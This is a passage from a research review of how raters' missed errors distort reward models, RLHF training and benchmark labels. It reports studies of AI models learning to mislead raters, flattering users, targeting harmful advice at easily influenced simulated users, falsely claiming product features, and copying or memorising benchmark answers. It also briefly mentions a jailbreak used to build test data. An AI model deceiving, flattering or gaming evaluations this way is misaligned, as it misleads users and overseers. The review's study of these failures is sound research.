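The lower figure, 79% of peak accuracy, can be close to guessing, which scores 50%. A reward model that peaked at 65% would fall to 51%. The reward models' probabilities moved toward 50% instead of reversing, as the formula for random flips predicts. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy partly on held-out labels from the same datasets, which would be a poor way to detect systematic misses. If raters pick the flawed answer 56% of the time, a reward model that scores the flawed answer higher agrees with more of their labels than one that scores the correct answer higher.

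In a later study of random label flips, Im and Li trained models to distinguish statements that expressed a particular attitude from those that didn't, and flipped up to half of the labels. When the attitude was a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between parties that have no contact), the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy stayed high until the noise was severe. When it was a desire to remove safety precautions, the representations were closer together, and accuracy fell at much lower noise levels.

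A sound answer and a subtly flawed one may differ by a single word, so they are probably close together as well. If so, even random rating mistakes would harm what a reward model learns about subtle errors more than what it learns about obvious ones. Im and Li didn't test such pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested their correction by having a language model write 20 answers to each prompt and a reward model pick the best. GPT-5 then judged whether the pick beat the language model's default answer. The table shows how often it did:

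| Language model and data | Reward model's training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Ordinary | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Corrected | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Ordinary | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Corrected | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the answers picked by the ordinary reward model for Qwen lost to the default answer more often than they won. The correction helped in every reported case, even without added flips, perhaps because the original labels already contained noise. But the added flips were again random, so the results don't show that the correction would help with errors that raters systematically miss.

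The nearest experiment on a one-sided fault concerns labels from AI models. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a large number of AI labels with a small number of human ones, which they treat as correct. If the AI labels push each training step off course by an amount B, collecting more of them leaves B unchanged. Giving human labels the weight w in correcting the AI labels reduces the error to (1 − w)B, but it also adds noise, because there are so few human labels. With n human labels, and with S as the variance in them that the AI labels don't explain, the best weight is approximately:

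w = B² / (B² + S/n)

The weight on the human labels, w, is zero if the AI labels have no bias, and it approaches 1 as the bias or the number of human labels grows. In a synthetic test, the method relied almost entirely on the AI labels when they were unbiased and combined both sets when they were biased. A company could use the same method with ordinary raters' labels in place of the AI labels and a small set of expert verdicts in place of the human ones, provided the experts don't miss the same errors as the raters.

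### Critics trained without planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues offer a more realistic but less controlled comparison. They trained their critics with a reward model that had learned from raters' rankings of critiques. Most of the critiques were about code with planted bugs, and the rest were about unaltered ChatGPT code, for which raters had no reference description. They also trained critics without any of the planted-bug data, and these did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs.

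Training on unaltered code should, if anything, have prepared the models better for natural bugs, so it is surprising that they did worse on them. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code, and they suspect that this lower agreement produced a worse reward model.

That explanation is plausible, but other differences between the training sets could also account for the result. Many unaltered answers contain no serious error, so they give a critic less practice at finding one. The planted-bug rankings also included a critique by the person who planted the bug, which gave the reward model an example of a critique that caught the error well. Leaving out the planted bugs probably cut the training data by more than half, since the reported text lengths imply about 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 without.

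The evidence is weak in other ways. GPT-4 evaluated these critics using questions modeled on those that human raters normally answered. The researchers report neither a human evaluation of the critics nor the reward model's accuracy. Even if low agreement was the cause, the result doesn't show whether raters' mistakes were random or systematic. Training on the same planted bugs but hiding the descriptions from raters would come much closer to testing the effect of agreement.

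### Reward models that predict disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement among raters only by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores. A small gap could mean that raters all find the answers equally good or that they have strong and opposite views.

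In practice, reward models often stay too confident when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that the models favoured one answer about as decisively as when raters agreed, and that training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's didn't fix this. Skywork, a large public reward model, gave its preferred answer an average 76% chance of winning even on pairs that most raters had called a tie, compared with 84% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner.

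One alternative is to predict a spread as well as a mean. The reward for an answer is then a bell curve, and a rater's opinion is a draw from it. If m is the mean and v is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B))

Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a point. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, A wins 64% of the time.

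Zhang and colleagues trained such a model to reproduce the full range of raters' verdicts, including ties and slight preferences. It predicted which answer raters preferred as accurately as an ordinary reward model did (66% on MultiPref). It was better at detecting disputes, though still only modestly accurate. Given one pair that raters strongly disputed and one on which they agreed, it would rank the disputed pair as more contentious about 62% of the time. The ordinary reward model, if a smaller gap between its scores is taken as a sign of dispute, would do so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

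Choices between pairs alone don't determine the spread. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged. They solve this with two rough labels for each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of opinions place an answer above the low threshold and 50% above the high one, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation 1. In their tests, adding these labels improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them.

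Predicting the spread of raters' scores could help find subtle errors, because an answer that most raters like and a few reject is worth checking again. But the spread doesn't show why raters disagree. And if every rater misses the error, the reward model predicts a high mean score and a small spread, so it overrates the answer with high confidence.

### Whether to drop disputed pairs

Some developers leave disputed pairs out of their data. The original public release of HelpSteer2, for example, excluded pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. There is a reasonable case for this, since most disputes in such data are about taste, and training on the majority's view teaches a model to satisfy one group of users at another's expense. If the label noise is random, disputed labels are also the least reliable. Gao and colleagues found that removing low-confidence preferences helped considerably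 against some types of noise.

For subtle errors, though, the disputed pairs may be the only ones in which any rater noticed the error. Errors contributed to some of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues examined, and dropping such pairs removes the votes of raters who were right to dissent.

Keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree can strengthen a wrong majority. Suppose five raters judge each pair independently and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. If each rater picks the flawed answer 56% of the time, about 7% of pairs survive, and the flawed answer wins 77% of those. If each rater picks the flawed answer 42% of the time, it wins only 17% of the surviving pairs. The filter favors the answer most raters tend to pick, as a majority vote does but more strongly, so it helps only when most raters are already right.

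When raters may have missed an error, keeping every vote is safer than dropping disputed pairs, because the reward model at least learns that 44% chose the sound answer. That is not enough to rank the sound answer first. For questions of fact, somebody has to check which answer is right, and disputes help show where to look. Dropping pairs makes more sense when raters' comments show that the answers differ only in length or format.

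### Testing reward models on subtle errors

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested finished reward models. One example asks about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct answer, which says that the thought experiment illustrates superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the longer wrong answer a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

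RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts. For general chat, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) to make GPT-4o add factual errors to its own answers, and people checked that it had. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and automatic checks identified a correct answer and an incorrect one, so these errors are closer to the ones models make on their own. The other third of the prompts concern safety, where the choice is usually between a refusal and a full reply, so they are of little use for studying subtle errors.

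GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) calls a comparison "easy" when the correct answer has the more elaborate style and "hard" when the incorrect answer does.

The best reward models of 2024 averaged about 70% accuracy over all the comparisons. On the hard comparisons, one of the leading models scored 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. We would expect this pattern from a reward model that penalises errors but gives a larger bonus for style.

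RM-Bench's hard comparisons aren't entirely fair, however. In the chat section, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones more than 400. Someone could reasonably prefer a long, mostly correct explanation to one correct sentence, depending on how much the error matters. The benchmark also can't show where the preference for style came from. Raters who missed errors are one possible source, but a small reward model may also be unable to distinguish superposition from entanglement. To separate these causes, researchers could train two reward models on the same pairs, one with ordinary raters' labels and one with labels corrected by automatic tests.

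Reward models can also learn to favor the style of particular AI models, perhaps from the answers in their training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that this bias accounts for an average of only about 1% of the variation in how reward models rank answers, but 4% to 16% for some individual models.

Researchers were still using RM-Bench in late 2026, as in *RightDiff* (2026), but other tests avoid some of its weaknesses. JudgeBench, as described in *AdaJudge* (2026), contains 620 pairs of answers, each with one objectively correct answer and one incorrect one. The same model wrote both answers in a pair. The test measures whether a judge can recognise correctness, regardless of which answer raters would prefer. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 real pairs in which people preferred the answer with the less appealing style. Nobody rewrote these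 answers, so they are more natural than RM-Bench's. But the correct choice in each pair is the one a user voted for, so a reward model that detects an error the user missed loses a point.

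## Does training on such ratings make later errors harder to see?

A reward model that scores a polished, flawed answer above a plain, sound one can do harm once developers train a chatbot with it, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. If raters approve answers whose errors they miss, errors of that kind should make up a growing share of those that remain. This could happen through filtering, where training removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the others. It could also happen through drift, where the chatbot moves toward features that raters mistake for quality, such as a confident tone, and its errors become harder to notice.

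### Filtering and drift

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are sound, 20% contain a conspicuous error and 20% a subtle one. Raters approve 98% of the sound answers, 10% of those with a conspicuous error and 70% of those with a subtle one. If developers train the chatbot to imitate only the approved answers, and it does so perfectly, each kind of answer changes as follows:

new share = old share × approval rate / average approval rate

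| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound answers | 60% | 78.6% | 85.2% |
| Answers with a conspicuous error | 20% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Answers with a subtle error | 20% | 18.7% | 14.5% |
| Share of flawed answers that raters catch | 60% | 37.5% | 31.2% |

Flawed answers fall from 40% to about 15% of the total, so users are much better off. But raters catch only 31% of the flawed answers, down from 60%, even though no individual error has become subtler.

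Subtle errors can even become more common overall, because training increases the share of any kind of answer that raters approve more often than the average answer. On a hard task, a chatbot might start with 20% sound answers, 60% obvious errors and 20% subtle ones. One round of training could then raise subtle errors to 35% of all answers and sound answers to about half.

Filtering therefore improves accuracy as long as raters approve sound answers more often than flawed ones. When drift occurs, approval can rise while accuracy stalls or falls. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one case of drift, in which preference data bias the reward, and then the model, toward agreeing with users.

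### Raters before and after training

The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025). The researchers trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests (34 on average).

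For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

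Next, 35 raters judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and both were paid more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programs |
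|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

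Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise in misses. Raters didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers instead trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and misses rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect reward, not training in general, caused most of the increase.

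The raters of programs also seem to have shared many mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the full tests. If they had erred independently, as many latent-truth models assume, two raters' verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The two-test reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the raters' correlation with one another.

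### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the reading experiment. They had planned to build on it, but noticed that their trained models gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the model's response, without any of the story.

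The model therefore could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check the answer against the story. Training could still improve the argument, so a rise in approval without a rise in accuracy is roughly what we would expect, even if raters were no worse than usual at finding errors. The programming task had a milder version of this fault, because the code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases.

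Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a reward model based on general human preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

They also restored the faults that left out the story, while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the story mattered for accuracy. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, didn't return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The older model or the original prompting must have contributed too, or the pattern may vary between runs.

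The original authors defend the design by arguing that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates realistic supervision. They also say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. In their view, intention is a matter of degree, and the model in their experiment still learned to mislead people without anyone meaning it to.

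The point about supervision has some force, since raters who skip the source are in much the same position as this reward model. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the chatbot, which can read it even when raters don't have time to. The raters in the final study also had the passage. Readers of the paper could easily miss all this, because an appendix lists the training inputs, which don't include the story, but doesn't discuss the omission.

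Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their re-examination doesn't show whether raters would find the corrected model's errors harder to catch than the earlier ones. Even if they did, raters would probably miss fewer errors in total, because the corrected model got 28% of questions wrong. If raters missed 47% of errors when the model was wrong 51% of the time, they would have to miss more than 85% of the corrected model's errors for the total to rise. Chandna and colleagues also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task, where the faults were less severe.

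They still accept the general argument that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but they doubt this experiment can show how often that happens in ordinary training with paid raters.

### Released model families

Released models offer more realistic evidence, but it is harder to interpret. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks. It classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant (refusing or not addressing the question).

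Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers. An avoidant answer is easy to spot, so this change resembles the hard-task example above, where subtle errors become more common as conspicuous failures disappear. In a separate study, people judging the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered difficult.

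Human ratings may not be the cause, though. The tuned BLOOM models learned from examples of many tasks, without a reward model, and they too avoided fewer questions and made more errors than the untuned versions. Training a model to answer every time may be enough to cause both changes. The participants were also mostly non-experts, and the models date from 2020 to 2023.

Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on human feedback may make models more assertive. At the same level of perceived quality, people rated Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained this way, as more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had tuned on preference scores without that method. Raters report fewer factual errors in assertive answers, so such a change could hide errors. But the models also differed in size, developer and training data. Command's results also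 suggest that a model can score well without being as assertive.

### Feedback from users

Unlike paid raters, users who click a thumbs-up or a heart aren't asked to check the answer. If the answer is wrong, they may not find out until much later, if at all. The clearest cases of drift in deployed systems involve this kind of user feedback.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour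 was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The OpenAI case shows that a model can drift toward what people like without the usual tests catching it. It is weaker evidence about subtle errors, because the flattery became obvious within days and OpenAI didn't report whether people missed more factual mistakes.

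*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experience at Meta, where researchers trained a reward model to predict which chatbot answers would receive a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. In live tests, a small weight on this reward increased hearts by 9.7% and a larger weight increased them by 28%. But scores fell on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The helpfulness model had learned from paid raters' comparisons, so here paid ratings helped reveal the damage from optimizing for user feedback. When trained too hard to earn hearts, the chatbot also repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", a fault that is easy to see.

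An average over all users can hide a problem that affects only a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them and gave that advice mainly to them. The trained models often scored no worse than before on common tests for flattery and toxic language. The simulated users were language models, some designed to be easily influenced, so the study doesn't show how often this happens with real users.

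### When a rating comes before the outcome

Raters cannot see some errors when they give their verdict, however carefully they read. A shopper may be delighted with a recommended television and discover only after delivery that it lacks the resolution they required. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants on such cases, using a large language model in place of human raters. The simulated rater judged one assistant's conversations immediately and the other's only after learning how the purchase had turned out.

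The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

| | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings couldn't distinguish the two assistants, although one led to much worse decisions. The test didn't include an assistant without either kind of training, but simulations in the same paper suggest that training on immediate feedback made advice worse than it was before training.

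*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that training on the same kind of immediate feedback made a Llama 3 assistant much more likely to say that a product had the feature a user wanted. The rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant's information didn't mention the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it ruled the feature out. Training added false claims as well as leaving existing ones in place, so filtering alone can't explain the result. This is stronger evidence for drift than the reading experiment, because the assistant, unlike the model in that experiment, had the facts. But the rater was simulated and couldn't see the product details, which is an extreme version of a human rater failing to check them.

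A developer watching the reward may not notice the damage from faulty ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), when the researcher secretly reversed people's preferences, they failed to notice 91% of the time. In a separate test with half the preference labels corrupted, choosing answers by their reward was no better than choosing at random, but the reward model's scores kept rising.

### How much of the argument survives

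Filtering is hard to avoid. If training on ratings works at all, and raters catch some errors more often than others, the errors they catch least will make up a larger share of those that remain. The catch rate can therefore fall even as the chatbot gets much better, so a falling rate shouldn't count as evidence that training has gone wrong.

Drift is well supported for user feedback and for simulated raters without access to the relevant facts. For paid raters who can see the source, it is plausible but poorly measured. Wen and colleagues found increases of 18 to 24 points in the errors that human raters missed, but the two reading figures come from models that mostly lacked access to the story, so they aren't reliable estimates for commercial chatbots. The programming result is more reliable, though it involved only ten raters and a reward that the researchers had designed to resemble human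 checking.

The next experiment could repeat the human study with the corrected reading setup. It would train one model on ordinary ratings and another on true correctness, stopping when both reached about the same accuracy. Raters would then judge wrong answers from both models to the same questions, with the same time limit. If they missed more errors from the model trained on ratings, the ratings would be the likely cause. Giving some raters half an hour instead of three minutes would also show whether the errors were still hard to find with more time.

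## What do missed errors do to evaluation sets?

Developers test new models on evaluation sets, whose gold labels depend on people who miss errors too. In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 100 contain a subtle error and a rater catches 30 of them. Suppose a company uses this rater's verdicts as gold labels for testing critics, and leave the rater's false alarms aside for simplicity. The set then lists 30 answers as flawed and 970 as sound, although 70 of the 970 are flawed too. Three programs would get these scores:

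| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finds all 100 errors | 30% | 100% | 46 | 93% |
| Finds only the rater's 30 errors | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| Never flags anything | – | 0% | 0 | 97% |

The perfect error-finder's 70 extra flags are all correct, but they count as false alarms, so its accuracy score is lower than that of a program that flags nothing. Smaller improvements are also penalised. A critic that finds the rater's 30 errors and 30 of the 70 the rater missed has a measured precision of 50%, and every further real error it finds lowers that figure.

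Recall isn't affected in this example, because the perfect error-finder still catches all 30 listed errors. A company could therefore measure recall on the listed errors and have an expert check a sample of the extra flags before calling them false.

### Errors that never enter the set

Recall is also misleading because a set built from errors that people caught leaves out the errors nobody caught, which makes raters look better than they are.

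Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are fairly easy, with a 55% chance that any given rater catches them, and the other 50 are hard, with a 5% chance. The average catch rate is 30%. The first rater catches about 27.5 easy errors and 2.5 hard ones, and these 30 become the evaluation set. A second rater with the same abilities would catch about 15 of them, or 51%. In general, the expected catch rate on such a set is:

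m + v/m

Here m is the average catch rate over all errors, and v is the variance of the catch rate across errors. In the example, m is 0.30 and v is 0.0625. There is no bias if every error is equally hard to catch. If two raters must report an error before it enters the set, the apparent catch rate rises to 55%.

The same bias affects critics if they find the same errors easy to catch as people do, but it is smaller if they tend to miss different errors. McAleese and colleagues' sample of natural bugs can have this bias because raters had already caught them.

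Some builders of evaluation sets deliberately remove solutions with errors that raters missed. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tests models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Three raters looked for the first wrong step in each AI-written solution, and the builders excluded any solution that had a wrong final answer but no error the raters could find. Some of these may have had a wrong reference answer, but the rest must have contained an error that the raters missed. This and other exclusions removed about 15% of the data.

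Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) faced a similar choice in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of five datasets of long solutions with expert notes on the errors. For the medical dataset, GPT-4 answered 319 exam questions and got 255 wrong, according to the exam's answer key. Two clinicians reviewed each answer without seeing the key, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. The main analysis leaves out 97 questions, 95 of which GPT-4 had got wrong, because neither clinician arrived at the key's answer.

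There were good reasons to leave them out, since the answer key might have been wrong, or the mostly British clinicians might have followed different medical standards from the American exam. But the exclusion removed more than a third of GPT-4's wrong answers, probably including many of the hardest to catch. Even of the 160 that remained, a single clinician recognised only 44% as flawed.

Another of the datasets, CELS, contains AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. A sentence counts as flawed only if at least two experts objected to it. Of the 2,786 sentences that drew any objection, 890 had only one objector, and the tests omit them. Some of those objections were surely mistaken or matters of opinion. When experts took the test, they caught 82% to 90% of the flawed sentences, but those figures exclude any real flaws that only one expert had noticed.

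### How often is the answer key wrong?

Many public evaluation sets, or benchmarks, use questions with an answer key instead of rated answers, and people overlook errors in keys too. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) gives an example from SciBench, a set of science problems. Event A has a probability of 0.8, event B has a probability of 0.5, and the probability that at least one happens is 0.9. The probability that both happen is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4, but the answer in the key is 0.9, which is impossible because it is higher than B's probability of 0.5.

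In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets and showed that label errors can change the ranking of models. MMLU-Redux later re-annotated questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The audits of 2025 and 2026 found faults in some of the hardest and most prestigious benchmarks.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but many still contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a revised version in June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350 in total (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

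Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of a written answer key, and these tests can also be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on adding features to real software, were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading.

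The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had nevertheless reached 80.3%. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have come from correct guesses about what a vague task required. Others may have come from copying. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

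These rates describe whole benchmarks. Many audits check only the items that models fail, and so find much higher rates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers an earlier coding benchmark of 500 tasks. The company examined 138 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

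The most detailed audit of this kind is *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists examined problems in their own subfields from six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they looked only at questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Of 308 apparent errors across all six, they attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to automatic graders that rejected correct answers, and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

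GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists reviewed the questions and excluded 86 of the 202 as faulty. The rise depends heavily on their judgment, because deleting 86 questions on which the model scored zero would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The result for CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists kept 49 of the 50 questions. They repaired 29 of them, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

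An audit that checks only answers marked wrong can find correct answers among them, but it misses cases where a model gave the same wrong answer as the key. Corrected scores from such audits may therefore be too high.

### When models disagree with the key

Checking every item takes a lot of work, so some researchers start with questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor examined 612 medical exam questions. On most of them, the leading models disagreed or none of the twelve models tested matched the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, still rejected it for 125 questions. On 94 of the questions where no model matched the key, at least eight models gave the same answer, and the key was judged faulty for 59 of those 94.

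That is a much better success rate than *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports for cybersecurity benchmarks. It flagged questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. Of 998 flagged questions that were checked, the key was wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Models can miss the same things, as raters can, so their agreement is a good reason to check a key but not enough to change it.

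AI auditors also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had two AI models check the photo labels in ImageNet-A, an image benchmark. The models jointly flagged only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that a human volunteer had found.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong labels

Guo mainly examines the common practice of making a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. Models are marked wrong on mislabeled items as well as hard ones, so the filter keeps both.

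The study used ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the object they show. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, and judged by the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 of the study's main classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong original labels.

ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark built with such a filter. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label according to the human relabelling. The other half includes sketches and unusual photographs. One volunteer checked a sample of these and judged the label wrong for 41% of the 143 images they could decide on. Weighting the two halves by size gives an error rate of 36% for the whole benchmark.

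The volunteer also overlooked 4 of 14 wrong ones in a separate set of images with known labels. Dividing 41% by this catch rate of 10/14 gives 57%. The correction raises the estimate for the whole benchmark to 44%, with a wide margin of error (36% to 59%).

For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of apparent errors are on images flagged as mislabelled. People supplied the flags for the ImageNet half of the images, and AI judges supplied the rest. On the ImageNet half alone, the range is 47% to 51%.

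Filtering doesn't always leave a benchmark with more wrong labels. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a model misclassified, but the volunteer found that 10% of its labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. People had selected clear images of single objects after the filtering, which may have helped keep the error rate down.

### Why wrong labels matter more as models improve

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's gold labels are wrong, that these questions are no harder than the rest, and that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If e is the model's true error rate and k the share of wrong labels, the share of its apparent errors that fall on wrong labels is:

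k / (k + (1 − k)e)

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent errors that fall on wrong labels |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 57.0% | 12% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

When the model improves from 90% to 99%, its true errors fall tenfold but its apparent errors fall by only a little more than half, and its score cannot exceed 95%. Real benchmarks have similar ceilings. According to *Jais 3* (2026), wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions in Arabic, to about 96%. Guo found the table's pattern in ordinary ImageNet images, where the share of a model's mistakes that fell on mislabeled images rose from 18% for AlexNet, an early neural network, to 42% for the most accurate model.

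However, an answer marked wrong on a mislabelled item may still be wrong. Guo rescored the best model on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, accepting only objects that people had found in each picture. This turned 26% of the model's original errors into correct answers, but also 13% of its original correct answers into errors, because the model had named objects that weren't there. Its accuracy rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%.

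Corrections usually change scores more than rankings. Removing the 125 suspect medical questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied. FrontierMath's corrections also raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore matter less to anyone who only wants to know which model is better, unless the scores are very close. In discussing benchmarks for identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* warns that a few per cent of wrong labels can decide the order when leading systems are within a point of one another.

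Wrong labels can also distort rankings when one model matches them more often than others do. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 97% has memorised half of the wrong labels in the example above. It scores 94.7% and beats the model with a true accuracy of 99%. Land (2026) found a possible case of this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, where one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that Land's method had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have seen the benchmark during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

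Gold labels taken from raters' verdicts are riskier still, because their mistakes aren't spread evenly. A critic that finds errors the raters missed is marked wrong for it, so the best critic can rank below a mediocre one, as in the batch of 1,000 answers. The benchmarks whose rankings held up after their labels were corrected mostly tested whether models could answer questions, so they don't show that rankings of critics would hold up as well.

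### Three ways to collect known errors
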